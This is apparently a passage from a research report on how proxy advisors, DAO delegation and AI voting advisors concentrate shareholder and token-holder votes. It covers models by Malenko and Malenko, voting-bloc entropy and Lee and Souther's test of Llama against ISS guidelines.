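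Regulators have started to ask whether investors who vote alike should count as acting together. Daly suggested in January that investment advisers who habitually follow the same proxy advisor on questions of corporate control might form a "group" under securities law, which would bring extra disclosure duties and trading restrictions. In *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices*, Asaro, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this a sharp departure from the SEC's earlier guidance and find it hard to see how two investors unaware of each other could be acting in concert.

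### How good advice can lead to worse decisions

None of this shows whether following an advisor is bad for companies. If ISS is usually right, perhaps more investors should follow it. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) models when this reasoning fails.

In the model, shareholders with one vote each decide on a proposal that is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value. They all want the right answer. Each can pay *c* for research that is right with probability *p*, or *f* for an advisor's recommendation that is right with probability *π*. A shareholder who buys neither votes at random. The advisor is honest and has no conflict of interest.

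A single vote matters only if the others are evenly split, so a shareholder's own research is worth

(*p* − ½) × (probability that the other votes split evenly).

Now suppose research and advice cost the same, and nobody else is doing research. A shareholder will buy whichever is more accurate, even if the advisor is right 66 percent of the time and research is right 65 percent of the time. But research would add information that the vote didn't have, while the recommendation only adds another copy of information already in it, including any mistake. When many shareholders make the cheaper or slightly more accurate choice, their errors stop cancelling out.

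Malenko and Malenko's 2016 draft of the paper contains a worked example with 35 shareholders. Research gives the right answer 65 percent of the time and costs a shareholder 1.5 percent of what is at stake for them. With no advisor, each shareholder has a 44.5 percent chance of doing research, and by the model's formulas the majority reaches the right decision about 79 percent of the time.

Then an advisor arrives whose recommendations are right 75 percent of the time. It earns the most by setting its fee just low enough that no shareholder does research. About a fifth of the shareholders buy the recommendation, the rest vote at random, and the majority is right only about 70 percent of the time. The advisor's information is better than any shareholder's, but its arrival makes the company's decisions worse. In this example, the advisor must be right more than 92 percent of the time for the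 company to be better off with it.

Several things have to be true for this to happen:

- Some shareholders would do research if the advisor didn't exist. If nobody would, the advisor has nothing to displace and can only help.
- Shareholders decide separately. A sole owner would bear the full cost of a bad decision and would choose sensibly between research and advice.
- The advice isn't accurate enough to make up for the research that it replaces. How accurate it must be depends on how well shareholders would have done alone.

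The first condition is probably the least likely to hold in practice. An index fund manager who stands to gain $4 from a vote won't study it with or without ISS, and neither will most people with a brokerage account. The model fits better where several large holders would each have sent an analyst to study a merger and now rely on the same report.

The advisor's fee also affects how well shareholders decide. In the published version, Malenko and Malenko show that an imprecise advisor does harm at any fee, however small. Cutting the fee makes things worse when some shareholders are still doing research, because it encourages them to stop. Once nobody is doing research, a lower fee helps by replacing random votes with informed ones. In the example with 35 shareholders, if the advice were practically free, everyone would follow it and the decision would be right exactly as often as the advisor.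 The advisor would then need to be right about 79 percent of the time, instead of 92 percent, to leave the company no worse off. An AI advisor that costs almost nothing therefore needs to be right less often than ISS does to avoid doing harm, although all the shareholders will vote the wrong way whenever its advice is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that real advisors fall short of this standard. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* measures ISS's power over a company by the fraction of its shares held by mutual funds that have usually voted with ISS. Greater ISS power was associated with lower company value where large holders had good reason to do their own research, but it could help where shareholders held only small stakes. This is close to what Malenko and Malenko's first condition predicts.

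Matsusaka and Shu (2022) asked more directly whether advice led mutual funds to vote as they would have if informed. Between 2004 and 2017, Glass Lewis's advice generally did, but ISS's advice more often than not moved funds away from those votes, possibly because of pressure from socially minded investors. These results depend on estimating how an informed fund would have voted, which nobody can observe.

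An advisor might also have commercial reasons to give advice that isn't worth copying. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2026) models an advisor that gains from slanting its recommendations while keeping its research reports accurate. Investors would then be well served by reading the report but not by copying the recommendation.

### Advice as a prompt for research

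Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?* by adding the company's board to the model. The board makes a recommendation first, and it knows at least as much as any single shareholder. With no proxy advisor, shareholders approve whatever the board proposes. Suppose one of them did research and found a reason to vote no. Her vote would matter only if the other shareholders were evenly split. In that case, their information would cancel out, and she would have only her own judgment to weigh against the board's better one. She would vote yes anyway, so she has no reason to do the research.

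A proxy advisor changes this when it disagrees with the board. The two recommendations then roughly offset each other, so a little research can decide a shareholder's vote. Shareholders can use the advisor as a filter, approving proposals on which it agrees with the board and studying the rest. The effect is strongest when the board and the advisor are about equally well informed, because their disagreement is then most informative about how doubtful the proposal is.

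The two models differ mainly on what shareholders would do without an advisor. Malenko and Malenko assume that many would do research, while Buechel and colleagues assume that they would defer to management. The second assumption seems more realistic for ordinary proposals. But Buechel and colleagues' argument also requires shareholders to have the time and the will to do research after seeing the advice. A fund whose ballot goes out automatically gives up that time, unless it has arranged to hold back disputed votes.

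*Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) uses Glass Lewis records that show whether each fund's vote was submitted automatically or by a person. Funds were much more likely to vote manually at meetings with a proxy contest or another major proposal, or when an advisor had opposed management. Manual voting at a company also rose sharply when it had its first contentious event. A manual vote doesn't prove that anyone considered it carefully, but the pattern looks more like funds selecting which votes to review than following advice blindly.

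### Companies that adapt before the vote

An advisor's policies can change what companies do as well as how shareholders vote. Delaware judge Leo Strine, whom Choi and colleagues quote, described powerful chief executives going "on bended knee" to ISS's offices in Maryland to argue their case on mergers and pay. It is easier for a company to follow ISS's policies from the start than to argue its case later.

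Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015) studied companies that changed their pay plans to satisfy proxy advisors. Dey, Starkweather and White cite the study among research linking advisors to more standardized pay plans and lower company value. A research review from the Manhattan Institute also reports that companies respond to advisors' recommendations, including when they design company-wide stock plans. Pay that suits a bank may not suit a biotechnology company with no revenue, so a plan written to pass one set of rules can fit a company poorly even if each rule is reasonable.

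Boards have practical reasons to comply. Even a pay plan that passes can embarrass the company, since investors commonly treat opposition above 20 or 30 percent as a demand for change. ISS may recommend voting against directors if a company responds inadequately to a pay vote with less than 70 percent support, and Glass Lewis applies more scrutiny to companies below 75 percent. A negative ISS recommendation lowers support by about 25 percentage points, so it can push a plan that would have passed comfortably below these thresholds and put directors' own seats at risk.

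This pressure isn't always harmful. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* compares companies near the level of support at which ISS reviews how well a board consults shareholders. The companies it reviewed soon began talking to shareholders more, especially those whose boards had weaker incentives to look after them. The increase lasted, and shareholders seem to have valued it.

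When companies change their pay plans in advance to satisfy an advisor, voting studies understate the advisor's influence. If a board drops a bonus because ISS would object, the plan gets a positive recommendation and 93 percent support. The data then show shareholders agreeing with ISS but miss its effect on the plan. The plans ISS does oppose come from boards that didn't know its rules or refused to follow them.

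### The case for following an advisor

Gosling defends proxy advice in *Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance*, arguing that it makes no sense for every investor to extract the same information from the same proxy statements, and that ISS would struggle to keep its clients if it were as bad as its critics say. The first point is hard to dispute for a small fund with shares in 3,000 companies. The second is weaker, because a fund may be content with mediocre advice when a wrong vote costs it almost nothing. In Malenko and Malenko's model, shareholders choose to pay for recommendations that leave them all worse off.

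A better defence is that much of the advice isn't shared. Most studies cover only benchmark recommendations, the standard ones an advisor issues under its own policy. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick found that about 80 percent of the funds using Glass Lewis's platform had a custom policy, which Glass Lewis applied to each proposal. On average, the custom recommendations differed from the benchmark on more than 20 percent of ballots, and more often for environmental, social or governance proposals. ISS has said that about 86 percent of the shares it processed in 2022 were voted under custom policies.

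A single recommendation can't suit every investor. *Market for Proxy Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025) shows in a model that competing advisors will aim their advice at the average investor, which can lead to different results from those fully informed shareholders would choose. With custom policies, a Catholic charity and a hedge fund can use the same advisor and vote differently.

Custom policies vary widely, however. Some Glass Lewis clients make only a few changes to the benchmark, which the firm classes as low customization, while others write almost the whole policy themselves. Some choose a ready-made policy, such as the ones for public pension funds or Catholic investors, and mostly let their votes go out automatically. On some kinds of proposal, funds with custom policies departed from the benchmark in up to half of their automatic votes. Earlier researchers often took such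 departures as a sign of independent research, but nobody had reviewed these proposals after the fund wrote its policy.

Customization also leaves one source of correlated error in place, because the advisor still reads the documents for every client. If Glass Lewis gets a director's attendance record wrong, every policy with a rule about attendance will produce the wrong vote, however much the policies otherwise differ.

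Large investors are a further check because they have the staff to disagree. Malenko and Shen found that ISS had less influence where ownership was concentrated in big holders. In *Optional Shareholder Voting*, Iliev and Lowry (2026) studied institutional managers other than mutual funds, including hedge funds, activists and private wealth firms. Only 44 percent of these managers vote on say-on-pay, but the shares they vote are worth twice as much as those voted by mutual funds. Managers with large positions support management 4 percentage points less often than mutual funds and appear to monitor companies more closely. Managers with small positions tend to skip the vote or side with management, whereas mutual funds tend to follow ISS.

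That comparison is a reason for caution about the older estimates, because Iliev and Lowry's original figure of a quarter of funds and Shu's 20-point gap both describe mutual funds. Other institutions vote a larger dollar value of shares and appear to rely on ISS less, so applying the mutual fund results to all institutional shareholders would probably exaggerate how much of the vote moves together.

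### A market moving away from common recommendations

By Shu's count, ISS advised on 48 percent of the assets covered by proxy advice in 2021 and Glass Lewis on 42 percent. *Proxy Advisors* (Lux, 2026) still puts their combined share of the US market above 90 percent. ISS has more than 1,500 institutional clients and Glass Lewis more than 1,300. Investors unhappy with one firm have had few alternatives besides the other.

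AI now gives at least the largest firms another option. Lux reports that Wells Fargo, which manages $2.5 trillion, is moving from outside advisors to an AI-driven platform, as JPMorgan has done. Together the two manage more than $7 trillion, so their departure reduces the advisors' influence.

Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing benchmark recommendations and offer only customized advice. According to ICR's *Proxy Advisory Firms and the Future of Customized Stewardship*, the change is due by 2027, and ISS and the voting processor Broadridge are also moving towards advice tailored to each client. Glass Lewis completed its merger with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analysis, on September 23, 2026. Dina reports that the combined firm plans a single platform for investment analysis, sustainability data and voting, which clients now often handle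 in separate systems. An investor could then use one company's data to pick a stock, judge its environmental record and vote on its directors.

It is hard to say how many investors still follow benchmark advice in 2026. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick's voting records cover 2011 to 2017, Shu's market shares are for 2021, and Iliev and Lowry's new study describes a tendency to follow ISS but doesn't give a current rate. Measuring this will soon get harder, because researchers have measured influence by comparing votes with a recommendation that was the same for every client, and Glass Lewis will no longer produce one. If 1,300 clients get 1,300 sets of recommendations from one firm's software, an outsider will need to know what the policies behind them have in common before calling any two matching votes independent.

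## How voting power gathers in a few DAO delegates

DAO delegates are easier to study than proxy advisors because a blockchain records who assigned votes to whom and how each delegate voted. In several large DAOs, those records show that a handful of voters have enough voting power to decide most proposals, even though anyone can become a delegate.

### How a holder assigns votes

Suppose Alice buys 100 tokens in Compound, a lending protocol. She can't vote with them until she delegates them, either to her own address so she can vote herself, or to someone else's. Some other protocols, including the exchange Uniswap, have the same rule, as Messias, Pahari and colleagues explain in *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023).

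A token holder who delegates transfers only voting power. The tokens stay in the holder's wallet, so if Alice delegates her votes and then sells 40 tokens, her delegate automatically loses 40 votes (Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello, 2026, *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms*).

Leaving a delegate takes more effort than staying. The assignment lasts until Alice pays for another transaction to change it, and she can't easily overrule her delegate on a single proposal. In LiquidFeedback, a program for online voting, a member who votes directly suspends the delegation for that vote. *New Research on Power in Liquid Democracy* (Nitsche, 2026) describes a measure of power for such systems called expected voting weight. If 100 members delegate one vote each to Bob, and each has a 20 percent chance of voting directly, they add 80 to his expected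 weight. To vote directly in Compound, Alice would have to take her votes back, and she may hear of a proposal too late to do so, because DAOs typically fix voting weights when someone creates the proposal.

An expiry date on delegations would at least make holders choose again. MakerDAO's delegation contracts expired after a year, and delegates then had to attract their supporters again (Fan, Shu and Xie, *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, 2025).

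### Why large delegates keep growing

Many holders choose a delegate on Tally, a website that serves Arbitrum, Compound, ENS, Uniswap and other DAOs. By default, Tally lists delegates by voting power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) criticizes the site for giving holders little help in finding a delegate who shares their views.

A holder who spends two minutes choosing a delegate will probably pick someone from the first screen of the list. Suppose the list is ranked by votes, and nine delegates have 100 votes each while a tenth has 101. If half of the next 1,000 votes go to whoever is at the top and the rest are spread evenly across all ten, the leader ends up with 651 votes and each rival with 150.

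Real leaders also earn some of their support. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Hall summarizes research with Sho Miyazaki on 18 DAOs, covering over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals from 2021 to 2023. Delegates who voted more often tended to receive more tokens. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions Over Tokens*, found that delegates' motivation and commitment attracted delegations. Messias and Ide cite work on Uniswap in which delegates with a record of successful proposals tended to have more delegated votes, as did those with ties to major venture capital firms.

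None of these findings comes from an experiment that shuffled the list for some visitors and not others, which would directly separate the effect of merit from that of placement. Hall nevertheless recommends that DAOs not sort delegates by size. Hall is also an adviser to the research team at a16z crypto, which is part of a venture capital firm. The firm's addresses are among the most popular delegates in Compound and Uniswap, so the recommendation, if anything, goes against its interest.

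### Measuring concentration address by address

Take a DAO with five holders. One has 60 tokens and the others have 10 each.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to nearly 1, when one of many holders has everything. It is the average gap between two holders, divided by twice the average holding. In an example with five holders and an average holding of 20 tokens, the gap averages 16 tokens over all 25 ordered pairs, including each holder paired with themselves. The Gini coefficient is therefore 16/40, or 0.4.

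The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together have more than half the tokens. Here it is 1, because the largest holder has 60 percent.

The number of voters needed for a majority is similar, but it counts only the votes cast on a particular proposal. If the largest holder stays away and the other four vote, a majority takes three of them, but low turnout usually lowers the number. A DAO with 1,000 equal holders has a Gini coefficient of 0 and a Nakamoto coefficient of 501, but if only five of them vote on a proposal, three people decide it.

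### Counting voters who act alike as one bloc

These measures treat every address as a separate voter. Someone with 51 percent of the tokens could spread them over a thousand addresses, and the DAO would look decentralized. A DAO also looks decentralized when a thousand people all vote as one advisor suggests.

Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, propose a measure that avoids this. They first group voters whose interests align across a set of proposals, then add up each group's tokens, and finally calculate how evenly the tokens are divided among the groups. The simplest version depends only on the largest bloc:

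entropy = −log₂(largest bloc's share of all tokens)

A DAO that is entirely one bloc scores 0, and the score rises by 1 each time the largest bloc halves. Here is how it works out for 1,000 holders with one token each:

| What the holders do | Largest bloc | Voting-bloc entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All vote independently | 0.1% | 9.97 |
| 300 follow one AI advisor, 700 vote independently | 30% | 1.74 |
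| All follow one AI advisor | 100% | 0 |
| 700 don't vote, 300 vote independently | 70% | 0.51 |
| The same 700 delegate to seven independent people, 100 votes each | 10% | 3.32 |
| The same 700 delegate to one AI system | 70% | 0.51 |

Token ownership is the same in every row of this example, so researchers who measured only ownership would always get a Gini coefficient of 0 and a Nakamoto coefficient of 501, even in the row where a single AI system decides everything.

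The lower half of the table shows why Fábrega and colleagues think delegation often decentralizes a DAO. They treat people who don't vote as a bloc too, which they call the "inactivity whale". Delegation breaks up this bloc, provided that no delegate ends up larger than the bloc was.

It also shows a weakness in the score. The DAO scores 0.51 both when 700 holders are silent and when all 700 follow one AI system, but the other 300 decide every proposal in the first case and can't win any in the second. Anyone using the score to monitor AI delegates would also need to check turnout.

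In the formal definition, a bloc consists of voters who stand to gain or lose from the same outcomes, so a thousand holders with different goals could share an AI advisor and still count as a thousand blocs. But nobody can observe those gains and losses directly. In practice, Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from voting records, which places holders who always vote alike in one bloc. This method can also group people who agree independently, such as those who approve an urgent security fix, so the researchers suggest giving such popular proposals less weight.

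They tested the practical version on Uniswap, which holds a preliminary poll to build agreement before the binding vote. If the measure works, the binding vote should look more centralized than the poll, and it did. The average score fell from 0.78 to 0.66, which corresponds to the largest bloc growing from roughly 58 to 63 percent. This test is fairly easy, but a measure based on token balances would have failed it.

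Their scores for 34 DAOs can't be compared with those in the table above. They sorted each DAO's voters into three clusters, so no DAO could score more than log₂3, or about 1.58.

### How few voters it takes

On Compound's proposals, an average of 2.84 voters was enough to reach half of the votes cast, according to Messias, Pahari and colleagues. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) reports that an average of 3.25 voters was needed to meet the quorum and pass a proposal. The ten largest voters held about 58 percent of the voting power in Compound and 45 percent in Uniswap.

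These counts start with the biggest voters, so they describe the smallest group that could have carried a proposal. They don't show that three people overruled everyone else, since on average 89 percent of the votes on a Compound proposal were in favor, and removing any single voter would not have changed most results. But Messias and colleagues found signs that top voters form coalitions, so even 2.84 may overstate the number of voters who decided independently.

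Voting fees probably concentrated power further. Casting a vote on the blockchain cost $7.88 on average and as much as $294, which a large holder would barely notice but someone with $50 of tokens would rarely find worth paying.

Messias and Ide studied delegation using records up to June 2025. They found that the Gini coefficient of voting power was above 0.94 in each of Aave (another lending protocol), Compound, ENS, Uniswap and Nouns. Half of the delegated votes belonged to a single delegate in ENS, to 13 delegates in Compound and to 16 in Uniswap.

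About 92 percent of Uniswap's delegations are from holders to themselves, so nearly every "delegate" has exactly one delegator. This makes support look evenly spread in their figures, where Uniswap's Gini coefficient for the number of delegators per delegate is only 0.08. Among delegates with more than one delegator, the coefficient is 0.71.

It is less clear that delegation causes the concentration. Messias and Ide say that delegation amplifies the inequality in token ownership. Compound fits that description, since 19 addresses hold half its tokens but only 13 delegates hold half its delegated votes. In Uniswap, though, at most eight addresses hold half the tokens, while 16 delegates hold half the delegated votes. Ownership was already extremely unequal, and some of those addresses may be exchanges that hold tokens for many customers.

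Hall reports that only about 17 percent of voting power in the 18 DAOs was delegated, and that even the most powerful delegates tended to have a small fraction of all circulating tokens. They look dominant mainly because holders vote so few of the other tokens.

It is still unclear whether delegates want the same things as the holders they represent. Messias and Ide conclude that they often don't, which may be right, but their analysis doesn't establish it. They used language models to extract interests from 15,259 forum posts by 391 addresses, then grouped the posters by focus, such as finance or governance. They don't report how often delegates vote as their own delegators would. People who post on governance forums are also unlikely to resemble holders who delegate so that they can ignore governance.

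### What delegates offer in return

The most practical argument for delegates is that they help a DAO reach its quorum. If a DAO needs votes from 20 percent of its tokens and the holders who vote for themselves have 12 percent, no proposal can pass unless delegates bring at least another 8 percent. Hall found that participation rose substantially when DAOs set up websites that made delegating easier.

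On average, however, delegates voted on only 33 percent of proposals. The holders most likely to delegate already voted often, so delegation brought in fewer apathetic holders than its supporters had hoped. It may even encourage apathy. *The Impact of Delegation Mechanism on Governance Participation in DAOs* (Liu, Lu and Lu, 2025) found that users became less active in governance after DAOs introduced delegation.

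Supporters also argue that delegates know more than ordinary holders and can lose their position if they vote badly. Fan and colleagues tested both claims on 280 MakerDAO proposals from October 2021 to October 2023. To decide which votes were correct, they found the day one side's total passed half of the expected votes. They then checked whether MKR, MakerDAO's token, did better or worse that day than expected given the wider crypto market's movement. They counted the side that had passed half as correct if MKR did better, and the other side as correct if it did worse.

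By this standard, delegates were right only 44 percent of the time. They voted "yes" 82 percent of the time, although the researchers classed only 127 of the 280 proposals as good for the token. Someone who voted "yes" just as often but at random would have been right about 47 percent of the time.

Delegates who owned more MKR, or who had experience with the tokens or topics under discussion, were more likely to vote correctly. Those whose token holdings gave them interests that conflicted with MakerDAO's were less likely to. Holders seemed to notice how well delegates voted. When a delegate's voting record was one standard deviation better, the tokens delegated to them grew by an extra 1.5 percentage points over the next 30 days, compared with average growth of about 2 percent.

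A token's price on one day is a crude measure of whether a decision was wise. In one of the study's examples, MKR beat its predicted return by 13.6 percent on the decisive day, which is a lot to attribute to one poll. Several polls can also be decided on the same day, so one piece of unrelated news could make all of those votes look right or wrong. Still, a measure that was pure noise would be unlikely to correlate with delegates' holdings and expertise. The study is reasonable evidence that some delegates vote better than others and that holders reward them, but it doesn't show that MakerDAO made better decisions than it would have without delegates.

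In the laboratory experiments in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022), participants could delegate their votes to better-informed people. They did so more often than expected, and the groups did worse than when everyone voted or when people could abstain. A plausible reason is that they gave up too many independent opinions to gain a few better ones, much as shareholders do in Malenko and Malenko's model. MakerDAO's holders could at least watch their delegates' records over months.

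Watching can fade as trust grows. Fabi and colleagues model this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose holders think there is a 10 percent chance that a new delegate is malicious, and that a malicious delegate would attack the DAO on any given proposal with 20 percent probability. After ten proposals without an attack, the chance that the delegate is malicious has fallen to

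0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 1.2 percent.

At that point it is rational to stop checking, which is what a patient attacker wants. In the model, malicious delegates may work harder than honest ones at first. Fabi and colleagues found only 15 attempts to drain a treasury through a governance vote across the platforms they studied, so this danger is rare, though costly.

### The proposer's advantage

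A person can also lead a DAO vote without holding anyone's delegation. Balietti and colleagues found that the option a proposal's author voted for had a 58.8-point advantage in voting power. That figure adjusts for authors often backing the "yes" option and listing it first. Approving the proposal had a separate advantage of 27.1 points, and being listed first had one of 7.7 points.

Proposal authors' own tokens explain only about a third of the advantage. The rest was about 42 points when the author's choice was listed first and about 18 when it wasn't. Large holders weren't the main cause either, because the advantage was almost as big when the researchers counted each voter once instead of weighting votes by tokens.

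Proposal authors don't seem to be simply joining the side that is already winning, because they tend to vote early. Among proposals with at least ten voters, the author cast the first vote 54 percent of the time, and in the median case the tally included nobody else's voting power when the author voted.

Voting first still doesn't prove that authors persuade anyone. An author who has spent weeks on the forum probably knows what other members want before the ballot opens, and proposals the forum dislikes may never reach a vote. To separate influence from foresight, researchers would have to assign authors' choices at random or hide them from some voters.

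The advantage shrinks to between 27 and 33 points in the largest protocols. Balietti and colleagues interpret this as evidence that voters defer more to proposal authors when they have little reason to study a proposal. The advantage would also shrink if authors in large protocols held a smaller share of the tokens. Deference is plausible because most holders gain little from reading proposals, but its size is unknown.

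### Which findings would hold for AI delegates

Fabi and colleagues found a few delegates that were applications, some of which paid people to take part. These applications had negligible voting power, so there is no direct evidence yet about how holders treat software that seeks a large delegation.

An AI delegate at the top of Tally's list should benefit from its position just as a person does, and its supporters should find it just as awkward to leave. It would also never need to miss a vote, which would help proposals reach quorum regardless of how well it voted.

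AI systems could weaken or strengthen the proposer's advantage. A system given only the proposal would have no information about how its author voted, while one also given the live tally might follow the author's vote more reliably than people do.

Findings about motivation, expertise and incentives are harder to apply to software. Software has no savings in MKR to align its interests with those of other holders, although its operator might. MakerDAO's rules for recognized delegates, who could be paid, also relied on delegates being people with reputations to protect. Recognized delegates had to disclose their identity and conflicts of interest and post an introductory video. They attracted 87 percent of new delegations.

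An AI system could easily satisfy the pay rules. Delegates received full pay if they voted in more than 90 percent of polls and explained their votes at a similar rate, which takes a person real work but costs almost nothing to do with a language model. Pay also rose with the square root of the tokens delegated, to favor smaller delegates. One delegate with 10,000 tokens could earn $12,000 a month, while four with 2,500 each could earn $24,000 in total. An operator would therefore have reason to run the same AI system under four names, if the DAO allowed it. The DAO could then look more decentralized by its Nakamoto coefficient, but the four delegates would count as one bloc under voting-bloc entropy as long as they voted alike.

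A track record is also less informative when an operator can replace the model behind a delegate without changing the delegate's name. If the operator does this after ten harmless votes, those votes are evidence about the old model and perhaps about the operator. A careful holder who knew of the change would raise the 1.2 percent estimate back towards 10 percent, but the delegate's address, voting history and place on the list would look the same.

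## How an AI advisor turns a proposal into a vote

An AI voting advisor gathers documents about a proposal, applies a policy or a description of the voter, and produces a vote, usually with reasons. A person may review the vote before it is cast. Two users with different policies can still share the same model, data or voting software, and any of these can make their votes more alike.

### From documents to ballot

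Suppose a shareholder asks a company to make its executives keep most of their stock until they retire. The advisor first collects the proposal, the shareholder's argument and the board's reply. It also needs a figure for how much stock the executives own, which may come from a data supplier. If the supplier has counted unexercised options as shares, every advisor that uses its figure will overstate the executives' holdings.

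The advisor then applies a policy. *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) reproduces the guideline ISS used for proposals like this one. ISS would consider whether the company had "rigorous" ownership rules or something similar, how much stock its executives actually held, whether any rules still applied after they left, and whether its pay practices had been a problem. The guideline doesn't define "rigorous", so the model has to decide whether holding three times one's salary in stock is enough. A client who writes its own policy but uses the same word will probably get the same interpretation from the same model.

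To get the vote itself, Lee and Souther asked their model for a single word, "for" or "against", and set it to always pick the most likely answer, so that the same prompt gave the same vote every time. This makes an advisor easy to audit, but it also removes the random variation that might otherwise split the votes of ten thousand users who send identical prompts. Other systems add a justification, which helps a reviewer, although a model can write plausible reasons for a bad vote.

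Reviewers don't have time to check every vote. J.P. Morgan Asset Management voted on about 100,000 proposals in 2025. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four people. Reviewers also can't spread this work evenly over the year. Will Goodwin, whose company Tumelo sells an AI research platform for proxy voting, told IPE that thousands of meetings fall in a short window and that research sometimes arrives only days before a meeting. So in practice, reviewers look at the votes that a rule has flagged. If the rule flags only votes on which the model's confidence was low, its high-confidence mistakes go through without review.

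| Step | What the advisor uses | What separate users may share |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Proposal, arguments, ownership and pay data, forum posts | Data supplier, search tool |
| Apply | A voting policy or a profile of the voter | Policy text, the model's reading of vague words |
| Produce | A language model and its instructions | Base model, prompt |
| Review | Flags, reasons, a person's time | The rule that decides which votes to flag |
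| Cast | A ballot platform or a smart contract | Platform, default settings |

### What counts as a good vote

Suppose an investor wants an oil company to publish figures on its methane leaks, even if that somewhat reduces profits. The proposal gets 30 percent of the vote and fails. An advisor that voted "for" matched the investor's wishes, although a vote "against" would have matched the outcome. The vote count doesn't show whether the company would have done better by publishing the figures.

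Researchers can easily check an advisor against vote outcomes because the results are public. To check it against a voter's wishes, they have to ask the voter. To find out whether a vote was right, they need an agreed goal, later evidence, and an estimate of what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way. The available studies mostly use the easiest of these three checks or compare the advisor with another advisor. Comparing advisors doesn't directly test any of the three.

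### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

Proxy IQ applies one manager's judgment to the shares that manager holds for its clients. It runs on Spectrum, JPMorgan's investment platform, which served more than 11,000 portfolios with over $3 trillion in assets at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive. In the US, Proxy IQ replaces both the data collection and the recommendations that outside firms provided.

Whether JPMorgan's staff or its AI platform, Proxy IQ, now decides its votes is less clear. Torrenzano (2026) writes in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that JPMorgan relies solely on the platform, and ESG Today reports that Proxy IQ covers every aspect of the US voting process. But in a memo to clients quoted by IPE, JPMorgan described the tool as an extension of the analysis that its portfolio managers, researchers and stewardship staff apply to every vote. These accounts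 could both be true if Proxy IQ prepares the material and people decide how to vote. The reports don't name the underlying model or give the rate at which staff depart from its recommendations. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether Proxy IQ informs decisions or supplies a default that people seldom change.

Rob Hardy, who used to run investment stewardship at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, expects AI to help with the "boring and routine stuff" but worries that managers will use it as an excuse to cut staff. He points out that managers also turned to proxy advisors because of cost. He wants pension funds and other asset owners to ask their managers which votes they automate, which ones a person always reviews, and what triggers a review.

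In-house systems should make the big managers' votes less alike than when everyone bought advice from ISS, at least where the managers' policies differ. The effect would be weaker if the managers built their systems on the same model and bought the same data. Smaller managers can't easily build their own systems, and a platform such as Tumelo's could leave many of them relying on one supplier again.

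### ISS's guidelines, applied by Llama

Lee and Souther's experiment is easier to inspect because they used public guidelines and a model anyone can download. They took 5,185 shareholder proposals from US annual meetings between 2009 and 2021, leaving out the few that management supported. For each proposal, they gave Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, the text, the sponsor's argument and the board's reply. For the 4,566 proposals covered by an ISS guideline, they ran the model again with the guideline added and ISS's name removed.

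On the proposals that guidelines covered, giving Llama the guidelines slightly lowered its overall agreement with ISS. It agreed on 75.0 percent of them with the guidelines, and its agreement without them works out at 75.6 percent from Lee and Souther's counts. Lee and Souther credit the guidelines with raising agreement from 71.7 percent to 75.0 percent, but the lower figure is for the full set, which includes 619 proposals that no guideline covered. Llama agreed with ISS on only 42.8 percent of those.

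What the guideline changed was which votes matched. The table sets Llama beside two rules that need no AI, with scores calculated from Lee and Souther's counts:

| Method, on the same 4,566 proposals | Agreement when ISS was for | Agreement when ISS was against | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without the guideline | 89.6% | 18.8% | 75.6% |
| Llama with the guideline | 85.3% | 33.3% | 75.0% |
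| Always vote "for" | 100% | 0% | 80.3% |
| Vote "for" unless the guideline leans against | 99.8% | 11.1% | 82.4% |

ISS supported four fifths of these proposals, so always voting "for" would have matched ISS more often than Llama did. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure. The share of ISS's objections that Llama reproduced is more useful, and the guideline raised it from about a fifth to a third. An investor who wanted to vote as ISS does would still have missed two thirds of the objections. Llama did somewhat better with Glass Lewis's guidelines, matching that firm on 64.4 percent of 2,164 proposals, while always voting "for" would have matched it on 60.0 percent.

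Llama sometimes fails to match ISS because the guidelines leave room for judgment or because ISS departs from them. The share of ISS guidelines that call for a case-by-case decision rose from 15 percent in 2010 to 45 percent in 2021. In 2021, Llama matched ISS on 62 percent of case-by-case proposals, compared with 80 percent of those that ISS said it would generally vote for. Disagreement was also more common when the guideline was long. In 2011, ISS opposed about two fifths of the proposals that its guidelines, as Lee and Souther classified them, required it to support without exception, so following the guidelines would have given the wrong prediction for those votes.

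The choice of model had a large effect on agreement with ISS. With Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, agreement was only 31.7 percent without guidelines and 66.3 percent with them. Rewording the instructions mattered much less. Agreement was 76.4 percent when Llama was told to follow the guideline strictly and 72.2 percent when it was told that it was a fund manager.

Lee and Souther focus more on the disagreements than the matches. Llama has no business with the companies it votes on, so they use it as a benchmark for detecting outside pressure on ISS. At companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant, 19.9 percent of cases involved ISS opposing a proposal that Llama supported, compared with 12.3 percent at other companies. They say this is consistent with companies influencing ISS but doesn't prove it, since companies that hire consultants may differ in other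 ways. The comparison also calls for caution because Llama supported two thirds of the proposals ISS opposed, so this kind of disagreement will be more common wherever ISS opposes more proposals, even if ISS has good reasons.

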